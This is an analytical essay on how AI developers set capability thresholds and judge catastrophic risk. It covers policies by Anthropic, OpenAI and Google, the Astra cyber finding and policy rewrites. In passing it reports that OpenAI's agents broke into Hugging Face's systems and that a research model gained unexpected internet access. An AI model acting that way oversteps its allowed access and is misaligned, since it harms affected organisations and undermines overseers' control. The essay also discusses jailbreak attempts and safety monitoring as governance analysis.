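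Google has recently moved towards graded bands like those at nuclear plants. It added "tracked" levels below its critical ones for weapons and for misalignment, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (Rijo, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the company's newest model against both kinds of level. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (AFP, 2026) reports that Google also kept that model from the general public at first.

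### The risk judgment inside a capability threshold

The main argument for capability thresholds is that evaluators can test a model before it harms anyone. A skeptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and a researcher who puts it at 25% can agree that a model passed a test, even though they are unlikely ever to agree on whether the risk has reached 5%.

The main argument against capability thresholds is that somebody still had to judge the risk when choosing them. OpenAI defines its thresholds as abilities that would bring a "meaningful" increase in the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This implies that P(U|C) is meaningfully higher than P(U|not C), but OpenAI doesn't say how much higher. In the September 2025 version of Google's policy, a model reaches the first level for weapons if its help would cause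 "additional expected harm at severe scale". An evaluator can't apply that definition without estimating risk.

When a developer publishes a capability threshold without a numerical risk forecast, its judgment is hard to correct because there is no published number to revise. If it had published a forecast of 1.5%, for example, and a laboratory trial then found that novices gain less from AI than experts expected, it could lower the forecast and move the threshold. The missing numbers also make it impossible to tell whether its biology and cybersecurity thresholds allow similar amounts of risk.

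In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that companies set a limit on risk, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds. They thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to decide releases directly, but could play a more direct part as they improved. The quantitative models in the previous section are attempts to calculate how capability thresholds relate to risk, but none of the four developers has published a risk limit in its policy.

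Capability thresholds have become harder to measure. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began requiring an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like". A threshold that depends on such assessments loses much of its advantage over a risk estimate.

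Verbal estimates of risk can also conceal large differences. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" in its models. The report gives four supporting arguments, and rates such misalignment "unlikely" based on two of them and "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two. Suppose "unlikely" means 15%, "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and each argument started from even odds. If the four arguments rest on independent evidence, the combined probability is about 0.6%. If they all rest on the same evidence, it could still be about 15%. Either figure might be called "very unlikely", and a reader can't check the step from the four arguments to the conclusion.

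A company that may release a model only if the risk is below 0.5% has a strong incentive to calculate 0.4%, so it is reasonable to worry about asking for numbers instead. But a company that judges the risk in words has the same incentive to conclude "unlikely", and outsiders would find that harder to challenge.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI isn't like dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. This is a good objection to publishing a single P(U|C), but it doesn't apply to separate forecasts with and without safeguards, like those in the biosecurity survey.

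### When a developer can't rule out a crossing

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, including filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. The company could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, though it hadn't concluded that the model could. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let a model keep the ordinary safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, so doubt was enough to require the stronger ones. In one of the company's tests, novices planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% with the model's help and 25% with only the internet.

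A rule of this kind depends on how likely it must be that a model has crossed the threshold before the developer acts. Anthropic didn't state a probability, but a risk limit would imply one. Suppose the yearly risk of an epidemic is 1.5% if the model has the ability and 0.3% if it doesn't, and the developer tolerates 0.5%. The overall risk is then 0.3% + 1.2% × *p*, where *p* is the chance that the model has the ability. That reaches 0.5% when *p* is one in six, so the developer should add safeguards at that point.

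Active Site's trial later that summer found no clear benefit to novices, though it couldn't rule out a large one. That result doesn't make the precaution a mistake, because a developer that acts whenever there is a one in six chance that a model has crossed a threshold should expect the precaution to be unnecessary five times out of six. OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

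OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at the Critical level. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. It stopped work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and let the rest continue.

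OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. It isn't clear how much of this slowdown the threshold caused, because the company also cited a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

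On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On a strict reading, smaller training runs should have stopped as well. OpenAI could reply that it made the formal finding only in September, when the safeguards existed. But if a company can finish its safeguards before its assessment, the halt may never apply. In OpenAI's favor, it began acting 25 days before the finding, when crossing the threshold was only a possibility.

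Deciding whether Astra met the threshold took considerable judgment. Astra scored 100% on an existing test of turning known flaws into working attacks, so that test could no longer measure its limits. OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and experts watched the model break into a hardened browser and gain full control of a hardened operating system. This is strong evidence about two targets, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems.

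OpenAI's evidence about safeguards doesn't amount to a risk estimate either. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get round its cybersecurity restrictions, compared with 59% for the previous model. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Other safeguards, such as classifiers and account monitoring, would then have to stop the attack, and OpenAI gave no figure for how often all the safeguards would fail together.

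### A threshold crossed by forecast

Either of two developments would meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, if the combined effect of computing power and better algorithms grows 9-fold in a normal year, it grows 81-fold in a year at double speed.

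For the second route, it is enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" the doubling. On November 10, 2026, the company told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing and points out that a day earlier the company had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the filing is about a trend and the earlier statement is about a single model.

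There is good reason to count expectations, because test scores show an acceleration only months after the research that caused it. Anthropic admitted that it had failed to notice an earlier acceleration until afterward. But counting expectations makes the condition C itself a forecast. Two people with the same data can disagree about whether AI has crossed the threshold, just as they can disagree about P(U|C), and nobody has said how probable the doubling must be to count as expected.

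Even the observed figures were close enough to the threshold to be disputed. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which read the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the company's own figures and thought the public version understated the speedup. In the example above, 1.97 would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference too small to affect any risk much. METR considered it plausible that AI had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations thought it more likely that it hadn't. The public can't settle the question, since Anthropic removed forecasts for future models from what METR could publish.

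Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic then activated part of its policy. The company's plan at this threshold includes ambitious security research and detailed logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of misconduct by people or models. Anthropic also plans to get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them, but the plan doesn't include an automatic pause. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had already met a version of the jailbreak goal for biological weapons in October.

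### Rewritten commitments

A developer can change a threshold because it has reconsidered the danger, because it will accept more danger, or because the old wording was unclear. These reasons are easy to confuse when a policy doesn't state a probability.

Anthropic seems to have changed its judgment of the risk from self-replication. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024 it made this ability a "checkpoint" that called only for more testing and preparation, because it had decided that the level of ability it first considered didn't justify those safeguards. This change fits the 2023 study, in which a self-replication finding moved the typical forecast of catastrophe only modestly. OpenAI also made self-replication a lower-priority "research category" in 2025, saying that nobody had worked out the danger well enough.

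Anthropic made a change eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 that is harder to classify. It stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, so a few employees capable of theft added little risk. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that the company had quietly lowered a requirement just before it had to meet it. Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but it would be more convincing if the company had reached this judgment well before it stood to benefit.

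The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy changed how much risk the company tolerates. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It now promises to delay a model that has crossed the research threshold if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety and Anthropic has yet to match them.

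Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up in more danger. The company would therefore sometimes compare the risk with its model to the risk without it, instead of asking whether the total risk is acceptable. It did not argue that the capabilities had turned out to be safer.

This comparison can be correct for each developer and still produce a bad result for everyone. Suppose five developers have similar models, and the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1% if none of them releases, 3% if one does, and 0.1 percentage points higher for each additional release. A developer that expects the other four to release sees that its own model would add only 0.1 points. If all five reason this way and release, the risk is 3.4%, although they could have kept it at 1% by not releasing.

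Anthropic guards against using this argument too freely. If the comparison plays a major role in a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report. The company also promises to say publicly when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, and says it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Critics think this is too little. Techkoll reports that in November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit chaired by Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* describes a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's organizers cited the abandoned pause commitment.

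Anthropic's July 2026 revision mostly concerned wording, but it affected which scenarios would cross the research threshold. Suppose AI progress would slow to half its usual pace without help from AI, but continues at its usual pace with that help. AI has then doubled the speed of progress compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, because such a trend might stay steady rather than accelerate. An expert who had read the threshold more broadly when making a conditional forecast would need to make a new one.

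OpenAI added an exception for competition before Anthropic did. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is also a change in risk tolerance, since a rival's release doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer.

In 2026 OpenAI mostly tightened its requirements, because it had come to see development itself as more dangerous. The framework had required safeguards against misalignment for cybersecurity models at the High level only when they were used internally on a large scale. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began monitoring all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. It estimated that the monitoring increased the computation needed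 to run the models it covered by about 20%.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. This unexpected event, rather than a model reaching a capability threshold, prompted the pause. The company now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

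### What the law requires

Regulators require developers to set thresholds but mostly let them choose where. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would have required Anthropic to explain its February rewrite, but wouldn't have prevented it. New York's RAISE Act is similar.

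Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which triggers legal duties. This threshold measures the computation used to train a model rather than its capabilities. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers are to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities and explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but the code doesn't set a maximum probability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the California and EU requirements, but the company still bases its decisions on its own Preparedness Framework.

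### Perplexity as a shared condition

Since each company chooses its own thresholds, none can be sure that its rivals will stop at the same point. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. This could solve the problem of the five developers above if all of them joined.

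One suggested way to measure when a model has reached a limit is perplexity, which describes how well the model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its perplexity over the two is 4, the geometric mean of 2 and 8. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity is continuous and easy to compute, and it doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as "significant help" to a novice.

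Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that limiting perplexity would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting text.

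Perplexity is also an awkward way to compare AI with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models predicted the next word better than humans, although the models were far worse at almost everything else. A limit set at human performance on this measure would have stopped AI development years ago. Setting any other limit would require a separate judgment about which score corresponds to dangerous ability.

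OpenAI offers a partial answer by proposing to use perplexity alongside other tests. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company wants the first safety check to examine how well people can monitor a model, but leaves open the threshold and what a developer must do to pass. Amodei would also restrict the speed of progress, with legal limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

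Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is the most serious for risk forecasters. Suppose that, at a given perplexity, the risk of catastrophe is 1% for models trained with little reinforcement learning and 5% for models trained with a lot. If half of the models are in each group, the overall risk, P(U|C), is 3%. If an agreement to limit perplexity led developers to train 90% of models with a lot of reinforcement learning, the risk would rise to 4.6%, and a forecast of 3% made before the agreement would be too low.
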